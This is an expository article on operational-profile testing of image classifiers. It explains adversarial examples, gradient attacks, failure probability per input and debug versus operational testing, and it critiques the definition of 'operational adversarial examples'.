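# Operational Adversarial Examples and Operational-Profile Testing of Deep Learning

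## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and operational profiles

Operational-profile testing of deep learning tests a trained model according to how people will use it. The tester estimates which inputs the model will receive in use and how often, and uses this estimate, called the operational profile, to choose tests and interpret their results. The approach comes from software reliability engineering, and the standard reference for the profile is John Musa's 1993 article "Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering". In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. They coined the term "operational adversarial example" for one that is relatively likely to occur in use.

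### Classifiers and their input space

A deep learning classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a row of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The input space $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible images of that size. If each number can take 256 values, $\mathcal{X}$ contains about $10^{7398}$ images, nearly all of which would look like static to a person.

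The classifier computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. During training, a loss function $L$ measures how badly this output fits the true label (the usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label). The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers then run the trained model on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. Test accuracy is the fraction of these images that the model labels correctly.

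Nobody can test a program or a classifier on every input. Musa and Ackerman (1989) made this point about ordinary programs in *Quantifying Software Validation*, and added that an input that runs successfully may differ from one that fails by a single bit out of thousands. Deep learning classifiers have the same weakness, and efficient methods exist for finding the inputs that expose it.

### Adversarial examples and how a gradient attack finds them

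Start from a seed, an image $x$ with known label $y$ that the model classifies correctly. Around it lies a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the seed. Researchers often measure distance with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon\}$$

With $\epsilon$ set to 8 brightness levels out of 256, a person would struggle to tell most images in the ball from the seed. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ in the ball that the model classifies wrongly. This definition works only if the ball is small enough that every image in it shows the same thing as the seed, since otherwise a change of label could be correct.

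Adversarial examples can arise without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues count both malicious alterations and benign ones, such as noise from the natural environment, as adversarial. They study only the benign kind because they consider an attacker's behaviour hard to describe as a probability distribution over inputs.

Even this small ball can contain some $10^{3780}$ images, so a blind search is a poor way to look for the bad ones. A gradient attack is much faster. It uses the same calculus as training, except that the weights now stay fixed and the image changes. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, repeats one step:

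$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering each of the image's 3,072 numbers increases the loss. The attack moves every number by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the result is outside the norm ball, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back. For the $L_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid brightness range. The attack stops when the label changes or the step budget runs out.

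Tiny changes can do this much damage because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, shifting each of the 3,072 input numbers by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss raises the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial L / \partial x_i|$. These contributions all add up, whereas those from random noise of the same size would mostly cancel.

A successful attack proves that at least one failing image exists near the seed, but it does not measure how much of the ball fails. An unsuccessful attack does not prove that the ball contains no failing images, since another starting point or more steps might have found one.

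Adversarial training puts the attack to work as a repair tool. In each round the developer attacks a batch of training images, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights on the altered images. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, the aim is to find

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_j)} L_\theta(x', y_j)$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The average gives each of the $n$ training images equal weight, however often users will send images of that kind. Zhao and colleagues also criticize existing adversarial training for ignoring the operational profile.

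### The operational profile and the failure probability

Musa and Ackerman describe an operational profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the input space. One program can have several profiles, so Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual written for the European Space Agency, tie a profile to a given product "in a given spectrum of uses". They observe that operating systems have dramatically different profiles from one user to another, and that users therefore experience very different reliability.

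With a profile in hand, the reliability of a classifier comes down to one number. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, call it the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, and write it as

$$\lambda = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

- $\lambda$ is the pmi, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input drawn from the profile. Its true value is unknown.
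- $x$ is one input and $\mathcal{X}$ is the input space.
- $I(x)$ is an indicator, equal to 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it does not.
- $Op(x)$ is the operational profile, written as a probability density. A density at one point is not itself a probability, but its integral over a region is the probability that the next input falls in that region.

The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs on which the classifier fails. If the inputs are discrete, it becomes a sum. In an invented example, two fleets of cars use a classifier that reads road signs and can receive only four inputs.

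| Input | Classifier's answer | $I(x)$ | Profile, southern fleet | Profile, northern fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in daylight | right | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Sign at dusk | right | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Sign in heavy rain | wrong | 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Sign under snow | wrong | 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

For the southern fleet, $\lambda = 0 \times 0.80 + 0 \times 0.15 + 1 \times 0.04 + 1 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. For the northern fleet, it is $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$. The software is identical, but northern drivers meet six times as many failures as southern drivers. Delivered reliability, the reliability that users experience, therefore depends on both the system and how it is used.

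*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines the failure probability of a conventional program by the same discrete sum, and reliability over $N$ uses as $(1-\lambda)^N$, the probability that none of them fails. The probability of classifying ten signs in a row without an error is about 0.60 in the south and 0.03 in the north. The formula assumes that successive inputs are drawn independently from the profile. Consecutive video frames are clearly not independent, so for a camera in a moving car it might make more sense to count each sign, rather than each frame, as one input.

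The older and more general measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is one unit of use on which a system succeeds or fails. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to equipment such as plant protection systems, which act only when called on, so counting demands makes more sense than counting hours. The pmi is the pfd of a classifier, where each image is a demand. Some writers use the abbreviation more narrowly. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, follows the industrial standard IEC 61508, in which PFD covers only dangerous failures of a safety function.

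That narrower usage points to a distinction between reliability, safety and security, which are easily confused. Reliability is the ability to keep providing the required service, without failure, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Security is the protection of systems and assets against threats, including deliberate attack. The pmi measures only reliability. Misreading a red traffic light as green endangers people, while misreading green as red mostly delays them, but each mistake adds to the pmi only according to how often it happens. To account for the difference, an assessor has to define a separate failure probability for the dangerous mistakes.

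### Debug testing and operational testing

Improving a model and deciding whether to release it require different tests. Musa and Ackerman listed both purposes among the functions of system testing: discovering failing inputs so that developers can correct the underlying faults, and validating that the software works well enough to pass to the next stage. Frankl and colleagues call the first debug testing and the second operational testing.

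Operational testing and debug testing differ most in how the tester picks inputs. An operational tester samples inputs with the probabilities they have in use and records any failures that occur. A debug tester picks inputs that seem likely to fail, regardless of the operational profile. Projected gradient descent is a very pure form of debug testing, since every step moves towards higher loss and the formula does not include the operational profile. Zhao, who prefers the term "acceptance testing" for operational testing, compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the manoeuvres the learner does badly, and operational testing to the driving examination, where an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

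Evidence from one kind of testing does not automatically support the other decision. Frankl and colleagues point out that when testers choose inputs in any way other than by sampling the profile, the chance of hitting a failure during testing need not be related to the chance of failure in use. Suppose that an attack finds an adversarial example near 900 of 1,000 seeds. The developer has 900 failures to learn from, though they may not matter much to users. This result does not imply that the pmi is 0.9, and it could be 0.2 or 0.0001.

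Operational testing, by contrast, is a slow way to collect failures for use in repairing the classifier. If the pmi is 1 in 10,000, the tester must draw and label 10,000 images on average to see one failure. The accuracy of the resulting estimate also depends on the accuracy of the operational profile.

The two kinds of testing differ in purpose, but a single test campaign can serve both purposes if the statistics are right. A tester may oversample the inputs that look likely to fail and then reweight the results to match the operational profile. Zhao gives the example of importance sampling, which weights each outcome by how common its input is in operation relative to how often the tester picked it. Reweighted tests also count as operational testing because they estimate failure in use.

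### Why test accuracy can mislead

Ordinary test accuracy looks like operational testing. The developer runs the model on a sample of images and counts the errors. But a sample is always a sample from something. If the test images come from a distribution with density $T(x)$, then as the test set grows, its accuracy approaches

$$1 - \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(x)\, T(x)\, dx$$

This equals $1 - \lambda$ if $T$ is the operational profile. It also equals $1 - \lambda$ if the failing inputs have the same total probability under both distributions, but nobody knows the failing inputs in advance, so only sampling from the profile guarantees this. For the road-sign classifier, a test set with equal numbers of the four inputs gives an accuracy of 50%, while the true accuracy is 95% for the southern fleet and 70% for the northern fleet.

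Developers usually have good reasons for not sampling from the profile. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on assessing reliability, note that developers normally collect training data that is balanced across categories because they want the model to do well on all of them. This makes particular sense when the profile is still unknown at training time or likely to change later. A test set split off from the same collection is also balanced.

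A balanced test set can make a classifier's error rate look higher or lower than it is in operation, and can even reverse a comparison between two classifiers. For example, a factory might produce 99% sound parts and 1% cracked ones, but test its classifiers on a set that is half sound and half cracked. Classifier A mislabels 1% of sound parts and 20% of cracked ones. Classifier B mislabels 5% of sound parts and 1% of cracked ones.

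| | Accuracy on the balanced test set | Accuracy in use ($1-\lambda$) | Missed cracks per 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 89.5% | 98.8% | 20 |
| Classifier B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 1 |

B scores much higher on the balanced test, yet it makes about four times as many errors in use. The factory may still want B, since a missed crack could do far more harm than a false alarm. The factory should make that judgement about severity openly instead of letting the proportions of a test set determine it.

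In this example, weighting each class's error rate by that class's share of operation recovers the true pmi. This works only if the images within each class also resemble those in use. If the photographs of cracked parts were taken in a well-lit laboratory and the factory is dim, correcting the class proportions still leaves the estimate wrong.

A perfectly representative test set can still be too small to show that a classifier is highly reliable. Zhao and colleagues stress that claiming high reliability with enough confidence takes many samples, because a good classifier rarely fails. For example, a classifier with a pmi of 0.001 has a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of labelling a thousand operational images without a mistake.

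## Why failures found by attacks differ from failures met in use

Gradient attacks supply a developer with failures much faster than operational testing does, but a classifier retrained on those failures will not necessarily fail less often in use. Zhao and colleagues warn that the gain in delivered reliability may be very modest. Their argument comes from work on conventional software:

- Testing and repair cost time and money, so a developer will only ever find and repair some of the failing inputs.
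- Users send some failing inputs far more often than others.
- A repair improves delivered reliability only by the amount of failure it prevents in use.
- So the number of failures found does not measure reliability, and the number repaired does not measure improvement.

Budgets still matter in deep learning, even though computers run attacks cheaply and the tester can reuse the seed's label for every image in the norm ball. There can be more failing images near a single seed than a developer could train on, and retraining and rechecking the model costs money.

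### How unequal failure frequencies can be

The classic evidence on how often faults cause failures comes from "Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products" (1984), by Edward Adams of IBM. A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is an occasion when the program misbehaves because of it. Adams wanted to know whether customers gain by installing repairs for faults that have not yet affected them. He traced the failure reports for nine widely used IBM products back to their causes and grouped the faults by how often each would make the program fail for one user. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures, which average out as follows.

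| Average time between failures from one such fault | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column shows each class's share of the failures, which comes from dividing its share of the faults by its time between failures and scaling the results to add up to 100%. There was about one 1.58-year fault for every eighty 5,000-year faults, yet the 1.58-year faults caused nearly forty times as many failures. Repairing everything in the top two rows would take 61.6% of the repair work and prevent 2.9% of the failures, while repairing everything in the bottom two would take 1.4% of the work and prevent 53.7%.

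In each of the nine products, between 31% and 35% of the faults belonged to the 5,000-year class. These faults came to light only because IBM had so many customers. *Software Metrics Programs*, a guide to collecting data on software defects, infers that each such failure probably happened once, to a single user among many thousands. According to Zhao, removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one 5-year fault prevents 0.2.

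Cobb and Mills used the same data to calculate that testing according to expected usage lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, which tries to run every path through a program. They were promoting a development method built around usage testing, and their figure assumes that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. A tester with good instincts about which faults matter would narrow the gap.

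*Software Metrics Programs* also describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80% of the faults that testers found before release were in modules that caused no failures afterwards. Thorough testing may have removed the faults from some of those modules, and customers may rarely have used others. Either way, the number of faults found in a module before release was a poor predictor of the failures it later caused.

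These percentages come from ordinary programs, and we shouldn't expect the same ones in a classifier, whose failures don't come from faulty lines of code. But the argument depends only on some failures being much more frequent than others. That is almost certainly true of an image classifier, because nearly all the images in a norm ball have pixel patterns that no camera will ever record.

### An example with three groups of inputs

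Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into three groups. Group A is everyday input, group B is less common and somewhat harder, and group C is very rare and very hard.

| Group | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to pmi | Failures in 1,000 tests of each group | Failures in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.00090 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 9.9% | 2% | 0.00198 | 20 | 198 |
| C | 0.1% | 50% | 0.00050 | 500 | 50 |
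| Total | 100% | | 0.00338 | 521 | 338 |

A group's contribution to the pmi is its share of use multiplied by its failure rate. If a tester tries a thousand inputs from each group, 96% of the failures will come from C. An attack would probably also favour C, because half the inputs in C already fail and the others are likely to have a failing input nearby.

If the developer repairs C completely, the pmi falls by 15%, from 0.00338 to 0.00288. Repairing B instead lowers it by 59%, to 0.00140. Even repairing A, where the tester saw a single failure in a thousand tests, would lower it by 27%.

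### When debug testing improves reliability more

Operational testing is not always the better way to improve a system. Frankl and colleagues worked out which kind of testing leaves behind the more reliable program once the developer has repaired everything the tests revealed. They divide the failing inputs into failure regions. A failure region is a set of failing inputs that one repair removes together, and each region $i$ has two numbers attached to it:

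- the failure rate $q_i$, which is the probability that the next input in use falls in the region
- the detection rate $d_i$, which is the probability that one debug test falls in the region

A debug tester who runs $T$ tests misses region $i$ with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, and a region that the tester misses goes on contributing $q_i$ to the failure probability. The expected failure probability after testing and repair is therefore

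$$E_{\text{debug}} = \sum_i q_i (1-d_i)^T \qquad\text{or}\qquad E_{\text{operational}} = \sum_i q_i (1-q_i)^T$$

The operational formula has $q_i$ in both places because an operational tester hits each region exactly as often as users do.

If there is only one region, debug testing does better whenever its detection rate $d$ is higher than operational testing's rate $q$. Debug tests may take more work to prepare, so suppose the same budget covers either $T_D$ debug tests or $T_O$ operational ones. For small rates, debug testing then does better when roughly $d\,T_D > q\,T_O$. With many regions, debug testing does better on average if it has the higher detection rate for every region. Frankl and colleagues suspect that people who trust debug testing usually assume this, and they call the assumption very strong.

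The three groups show what can happen when it fails. Suppose, generously, that finding one failure in a group is enough to repair the whole group, so that each group has one failure region. Suppose also that the attack's detection rate is 0.3 for C, 0.001 for B and 0.0001 for A. At first the attacker sees a failure about once in every three tests, and the operational tester about once in 300. After 1,000 tests and the resulting repairs, the expected pmi is 0.0015 with the attack and 0.0009 with operational testing. Frankl and colleagues describe an extreme version, the "debugger's nightmare", in which a program has a great many failure regions that debug tests find easily but users hardly ever reach. The debugger keeps finding failures to repair, but reliability barely changes.

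Debug testing does better when testers have good intuition about where failures lie and those failures also matter in use. The outcome also depends on the size of the test budget. In another example, a program has one failure region with a rate of 0.001 and 19 smaller ones with a rate of 0.0001 each, so its failure probability starts at 0.0029. The debug tests are good at finding the large region but rarely find the smaller ones.

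| Number of tests | Expected failure probability, debug testing | Expected failure probability, operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| about 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

The debug tester soon removes the large failure region and then makes almost no further progress, while the operational tester slowly removes the small ones. A developer can't determine the crossover point from the test results, because it depends on failure regions that nobody has found yet.

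A better average also does not guarantee a better chance of meeting a fixed target. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one failure region of rate 0.01 and five of rate 0.001. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.01, so the developer must repair either the large region or all five small ones. Each tester gets six tests. The debug tester runs one test in the part of the input space around each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The debug tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for the operational tester, but only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8%. If the debug tester's hit rate on the small regions rises to 70%, the chance of reaching the target becomes 17.6%, and with a perfect hit rate it is 100%. The benefit of debug testing in this example therefore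 depends heavily on how accurately the tester can guess where the failures are.

Frankl and colleagues conclude that once a system is so reliable that operational tests hardly ever fail, only debug testing offers any hope of improving it further, though debug testing can't demonstrate that the system has improved.

Their model assumes that a repair removes failures without creating new ones. This was already optimistic for ordinary programs. Cobb and Mills report that earlier attempts at repair had caused most of the failures Adams traced. The assumption is even more optimistic for neural networks, because retraining changes weights that the network uses for all its inputs, and adversarial training often lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. In the three-group example, repairing C lowers the overall failure probability by 0.0005. If the same retraining raises the failure rate in A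 from 0.1% to 0.156%, it cancels the whole gain, and a tester who keeps attacking only C would not notice.

### Failures that attacks miss

Attacks can also miss failures that users meet every day. A gradient attack with a limit of 8 brightness levels cannot produce most of the changes that happen to real photographs. If a picture of a road sign with a black border on a white background shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the border go from nearly 0 to nearly 255. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the shifted picture is then about thirty times as far from the original as the attack allows, although a person would not see any difference. Fog, dusk, a dirty lens, a new viewing angle or a replacement camera also change many pixels by more than 8 levels.

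Making the norm ball larger does not solve this. With $\epsilon = 128$, the ball around every seed contains the same uniformly grey image, because every brightness value from 0 to 255 is within 128 of the middle. That image shows no road sign, so the seed's label does not apply to it. A ball large enough to contain a foggy road sign also contains a vast number of images that are not road signs. Fog changes a picture in a structured way that a limit on each pixel's change does not capture.

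A test can also fail to reflect real use because testers often pick its seeds at random from an existing dataset. If one image in a thousand shows a sign under snow, a test with 1,000 seeds will include about one such image, even if the classifier will be used in a northern fleet where a fifth of the inputs show snow. Balancing the dataset by label doesn't help if the developer photographed nearly every sign in sunshine.

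Standard attacks also start only from seeds that the classifier gets right. This makes sense for studying how small changes break a correct answer, but it leaves out images that the classifier already gets wrong, which may be the failures that users meet most.

### Whether robustness to attacks carries over to natural changes

Attack tests would still be useful as a substitute if classifiers that resist small perturbations also coped well with weather, new cameras and unfamiliar places. Researchers call such changes in the inputs distribution shifts. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives examples including objects missing from the training data, the same object against a new background, and sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in training.

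Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether models that are robust to synthetic changes in images are also robust to natural ones. They evaluated 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions used existing images that a computer had altered with noise, simulated weather or adversarial perturbations, while the natural ones used variation from real data. They often found "little to no transfer" of robustness from the synthetic changes to the natural ones. Most techniques then in use for making models more robust gave no protection against the natural shifts.

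Simulated weather counted as synthetic in this comparison, as did adversarial examples, so replacing gradient attacks with simulated fog does not necessarily solve the problem. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but left models far from closing the gap. One plausible reason is that a more varied dataset contains more of the conditions in the natural test images, whereas perturbed copies of the old images add none.

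The comparison was unusually broad, and it is strong evidence against using attack robustness as a proxy for reliability in use. However, the models date from 2020 or earlier, and the size of the gap could be quite different for newer classifiers trained on much larger datasets. The finding also describes a pattern across many models, so a particular defence might still help with a particular natural change. A developer who hopes for this would need to test the defence on images from the intended setting.

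*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a more direct approach and tries to verify classifiers against natural kinds of change, which means proving that no change up to a given strength will alter the label. The experiments tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, all with ordinary training, on the first 100 test images that each labelled correctly. For shear, which slants the picture, the procedure verified 76 of the 100 images at strength 0.1 but only 4 at 0.2.

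An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the procedure may have reached its 20-minute limit before finishing. These classifiers had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't show whether such training helps against shear. It does show how narrow a guarantee can be even when the tester has chosen the right kind of change. If cameras in use slant pictures by 0.2, a certificate for 0.1 doesn't cover those pictures. The tester needs to know both what kinds of change occur in operation and how strong they are.

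### Severe failures and small groups of users

The analysis so far counts every failure equally. Frankl and colleagues make the same simplification. They judge a fault's importance only by how much it adds to the failure probability, while acknowledging that the consequences of failures can vary greatly. This is a serious limitation in the three-group example, because the advice to repair B first depends entirely on it. If C contains pedestrians at night and B contains parked cars, hardly anyone would agree to repair B first.

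An assessor can put severity into the calculation by giving each failure a weight. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of use, $\lambda_g$ its failure rate and $s_g$ the average harm from one of its failures. Then

$$\text{expected loss per input} = \sum_g w_g \, \lambda_g \, s_g$$

If every $s_g$ is 1, the expected loss equals the pmi. B contributes 0.00198 to the pmi and C contributes 0.0005, so repairing C prevents more harm than repairing B once a failure in C is about four times as bad as one in B. If a failure in C is a hundred times as bad as one in A or B, C accounts for 95% of the expected loss. To decide whether to repair B or C first, the developer therefore only needs to know whether a failure in C is clearly more or clearly less than four times as bad as one in B.

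Severity weights work less well for extremely rare disasters. The expected loss from such a disaster is a probability too small to measure multiplied by a harm that people may disagree about how to value, and a modest change in either can outweigh all the other terms in the sum. Many people would also object to letting many trivial improvements compensate for one more death.

If missed red lights and needless stops are covered by separate claims, each with its own limit, making few needless stops cannot compensate for missing too many red lights. Zhao likewise allows for separate severity categories when failures have different consequences. Frankl and colleagues note that their results could apply to each severity level on its own, so their warning about counting failures still holds among the severe ones. A hundred severe failures that users almost never trigger may matter less than one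 that they trigger every month.

A correct average may not describe the risk to a small group of users. Suppose that C consists of the people with a rare skin condition who use a medical image classifier, and that every user sends the same number of images. One user in a thousand then gets a wrong answer half the time. Repairing B raises the overall accuracy to 99.86% but changes nothing for these users. Under their own operational profile, the pmi is still 0.5.

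This calls for a claim about each group, measured against that group's own inputs. In the example, "failures in group C affect at most 0.05% of inputs" describes the same behaviour as "the classifier fails on at most 50% of inputs from group C", but it sounds reassuring because it divides by everyone's inputs, which hides the group again. If the developer's aim is to protect the worst-off group, C comes first after all, and an attack that finds failures in C may be a very good source of training examples. The developer would still need a representative sample of C's inputs to find out how often the classifier fails there.

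Such samples cost money to collect. Only one in a thousand inputs drawn from the operational profile belongs to C, so a tester who wants 500 of them has to draw about half a million inputs or, far more sensibly, sample from C directly. Someone must also decide which groups to make claims about. Age, skin tone, camera model, lighting and combinations of these can all matter. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, many of which will have too few members for a useful test, and a classifier can still fail on a group that nobody listed.

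## What makes an adversarial example operational

A tester who wants to concentrate on the failures that matter to users needs a rule for telling them apart from other adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues proposed one in a 2021 paper, where they define operational adversarial examples as those with a "relatively high chance to be seen in future operation". They also describe them as coming from the high-density area of the operational profile. These similar-sounding descriptions can pick out different examples.

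Zhao and colleagues published the paper as a "fast abstract", a short proposal in the supplemental volume of a conference on dependable systems. They outlined a five-step loop of testing and retraining, but reported no experiments and left the comparison with existing methods to later work. They also gave no number for "relatively high", so readers can judge the definition only on its reasoning.

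### Four kinds of adversarial example

Suppose a road-sign classifier trained mostly on photographs taken in a snowy country now runs in cars that drive only in a desert. It mislabels all four images below, although each is very close to a photograph of a stop sign that it labels correctly.

| Image of a stop sign | Looks natural | Resembles the training data | Likely in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in coloured speckle that an attack computed | no | no | no |
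| Lit green by a firework | yes | no | no |
| In light snowfall | yes | yes | no |
| Seen through dust, against a low sun | yes | no | yes |

All four pictures are adversarial examples, which only requires a failure close to a correctly labelled image. The firework picture is also natural-looking, because a photographer could have taken it. The snowfall picture is natural-looking too, and it lies inside the training distribution, meaning the training data contained many pictures like it. Only the dusty picture is operational, because these drivers meet dust and low sun most evenings.

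People easily confuse the training distribution with the operational profile. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) searched for adversarial examples in a high-density region of the input distribution, which they estimated from training data. This improves on some earlier methods, which only filtered out abnormal inputs, because a filter doesn't distinguish common inputs from fairly rare ones. But if cars were trained mostly on snowy roads and then used in a desert, the method would direct the search towards snow, which the cars would rarely encounter.

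### Whether operational examples must be natural

Zhao and colleagues claim that operational adversarial examples are always natural or realistic, "but not vice versa". The snowfall picture supports the second half of the claim, because it's realistic but a desert driver will hardly ever see anything like it. If the owner sells the cars to a buyer in the mountains, the same picture becomes operational.

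The first half works poorly for faults that look unnatural but occur often. Suppose one column of the camera's sensor sticks at full brightness whenever the car gets hot, drawing an unnatural-looking white line down the picture every afternoon. Huang and colleagues measure naturalness by how closely a test image resembles its clean seed. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where more decibels mean a closer match. In a 32 by 32 image, a stuck column that is 155 brightness levels too high gives about 19 decibels, while an attack that shifts every pixel value by 8 levels gives about 30. By this measure the attack image is much more natural, even though no camera will ever record it and drivers see the white line every day.

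If "natural" means "arising in ordinary use", the claim follows from the definition and gives the tester no extra guidance. Zhao and colleagues brought in naturalness for a practical reason. They expected estimates of the profile to be too coarse to compare individual inputs within a small cell of similar ones, so they proposed naturalness as a fallback there. That seems reasonable when nothing better is available, but a tester with a record of actual camera faults should use that instead.

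The white line also shows that a frequent failure need not be an adversarial example. A change of 155 levels puts the picture far outside a norm ball of 8 levels around the clean photograph. The picture can still be an adversarial example relative to another picture with the same white line, if the classifier labels that other picture correctly. Testers can therefore find such failures with a small norm ball if they take their seeds from real camera footage that includes faults.

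### Why high density does not mean high probability

If inputs vary continuously, every individual input has probability zero, even in the high-density area. Digital images are discrete, so each can have a nonzero probability, but it is too small to be useful. In a norm ball containing $10^{3780}$ images, the average probability per image is at most $10^{-3780}$.

Comparing densities instead doesn't solve the problem, because density depends on the scale of measurement. Consider a single pixel whose stored value $v$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Image files usually store something close to the square root of the light's intensity, so the intensity is roughly $z = v^2$. Suppose that stored values have the density $p_V(v) = 0.5 + v$. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the intensity:

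$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_V(v)}{|dz/dv|} = \frac{0.5 + v}{2v}$$

The denominator $|dz/dv|$ is the factor by which squaring stretches the scale near $v$. Where it is below 1, squaring pushes values closer together, so the density rises.

| | Dark pixel, $v = 0.2$ | Bright pixel, $v = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the stored value | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Density of the light intensity | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Probability that $v$ is within 0.05 of this value | 0.07 | 0.13 |

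The bright pixel has the higher density on the stored-value scale, but the dark pixel does on the intensity scale, even though the road and the camera are the same. The probabilities in the last row do not depend on the scale. For example, pixels with stored values from 0.15 to 0.25 have intensities from 0.0225 to 0.0625, and their probability is 0.07 on either scale.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that such reversals can be arbitrarily drastic. They considered any continuous distribution whose density is positive everywhere, with a score assigned to each input. If the scores vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density at each input equal its score. Stretching a single coordinate by the right amounts is enough. The choice of coordinates can therefore produce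 any ranking of the inputs by density, even when the true distribution is known exactly.

The result also applies to coordinates that a neural network has learned. Huang and colleagues measure density in such coordinates, so retraining the network that produces them could change which test images count as high-density.

Le Lan and Dinh were writing about anomaly detection, where programs flag low-density inputs as unusual. They argued that whether an input counts as unusual should not depend on the coordinates. In a commentary, appliedAI TransferLab reports that reviewers at a machine-learning conference rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. TransferLab agrees with the reviewers. It argues that no method that learns only from normal data can reliably find the unusual region if it has to allow for every possible change of coordinates, so the method must assume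 something about the coordinates. This is a reasonable defence of using density in anomaly detection, where people disagree about what an anomaly is. It doesn't justify the phrase "high density" here, because the chance that users send an image from a given set does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

High density can mislead even in a fixed coordinate system. TransferLab discusses the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but in 3,072 dimensions practically every sample lies about 55 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. A region at the centre is more probable than any other region of the same size, yet a tester who searched only there would test inputs that almost never occur.

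### Probability of a region, and a threshold

A sound definition should therefore state a region of inputs, a probability and a threshold. For a region $R$, the relevant probability is

$$m(R) = \int_{x \in R} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

For a region $R$ of the input space, $m(R)$ is the probability that the next input falls in $R$ and the classifier mislabels it. An adversarial example in $R$ is operational if $m(R)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

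The indicator $I(x)$ is needed because failures can be extremely rare even in a common region. Suppose stop signs at midday make up 10% of the inputs, and the classifier fails on them only when the picture contains a noise pattern that occurs once in $10^{12}$ pictures. Then $m(R)$ for midday signs is $10^{-13}$. If dusty stop signs make up 2% of the inputs and the classifier mislabels 5% of them, $m(R)$ for dusty signs is 0.001. A threshold of 0.0001 includes the dusty-sign failures and excludes the midday ones.

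The right threshold depends on how much use the system gets and how much harm a failure causes. A region with $m(R)$ of 1 in 10,000 would produce one failure every 50 days in a car that reads 200 signs a day, and 20 failures a day in a fleet of a thousand such cars.

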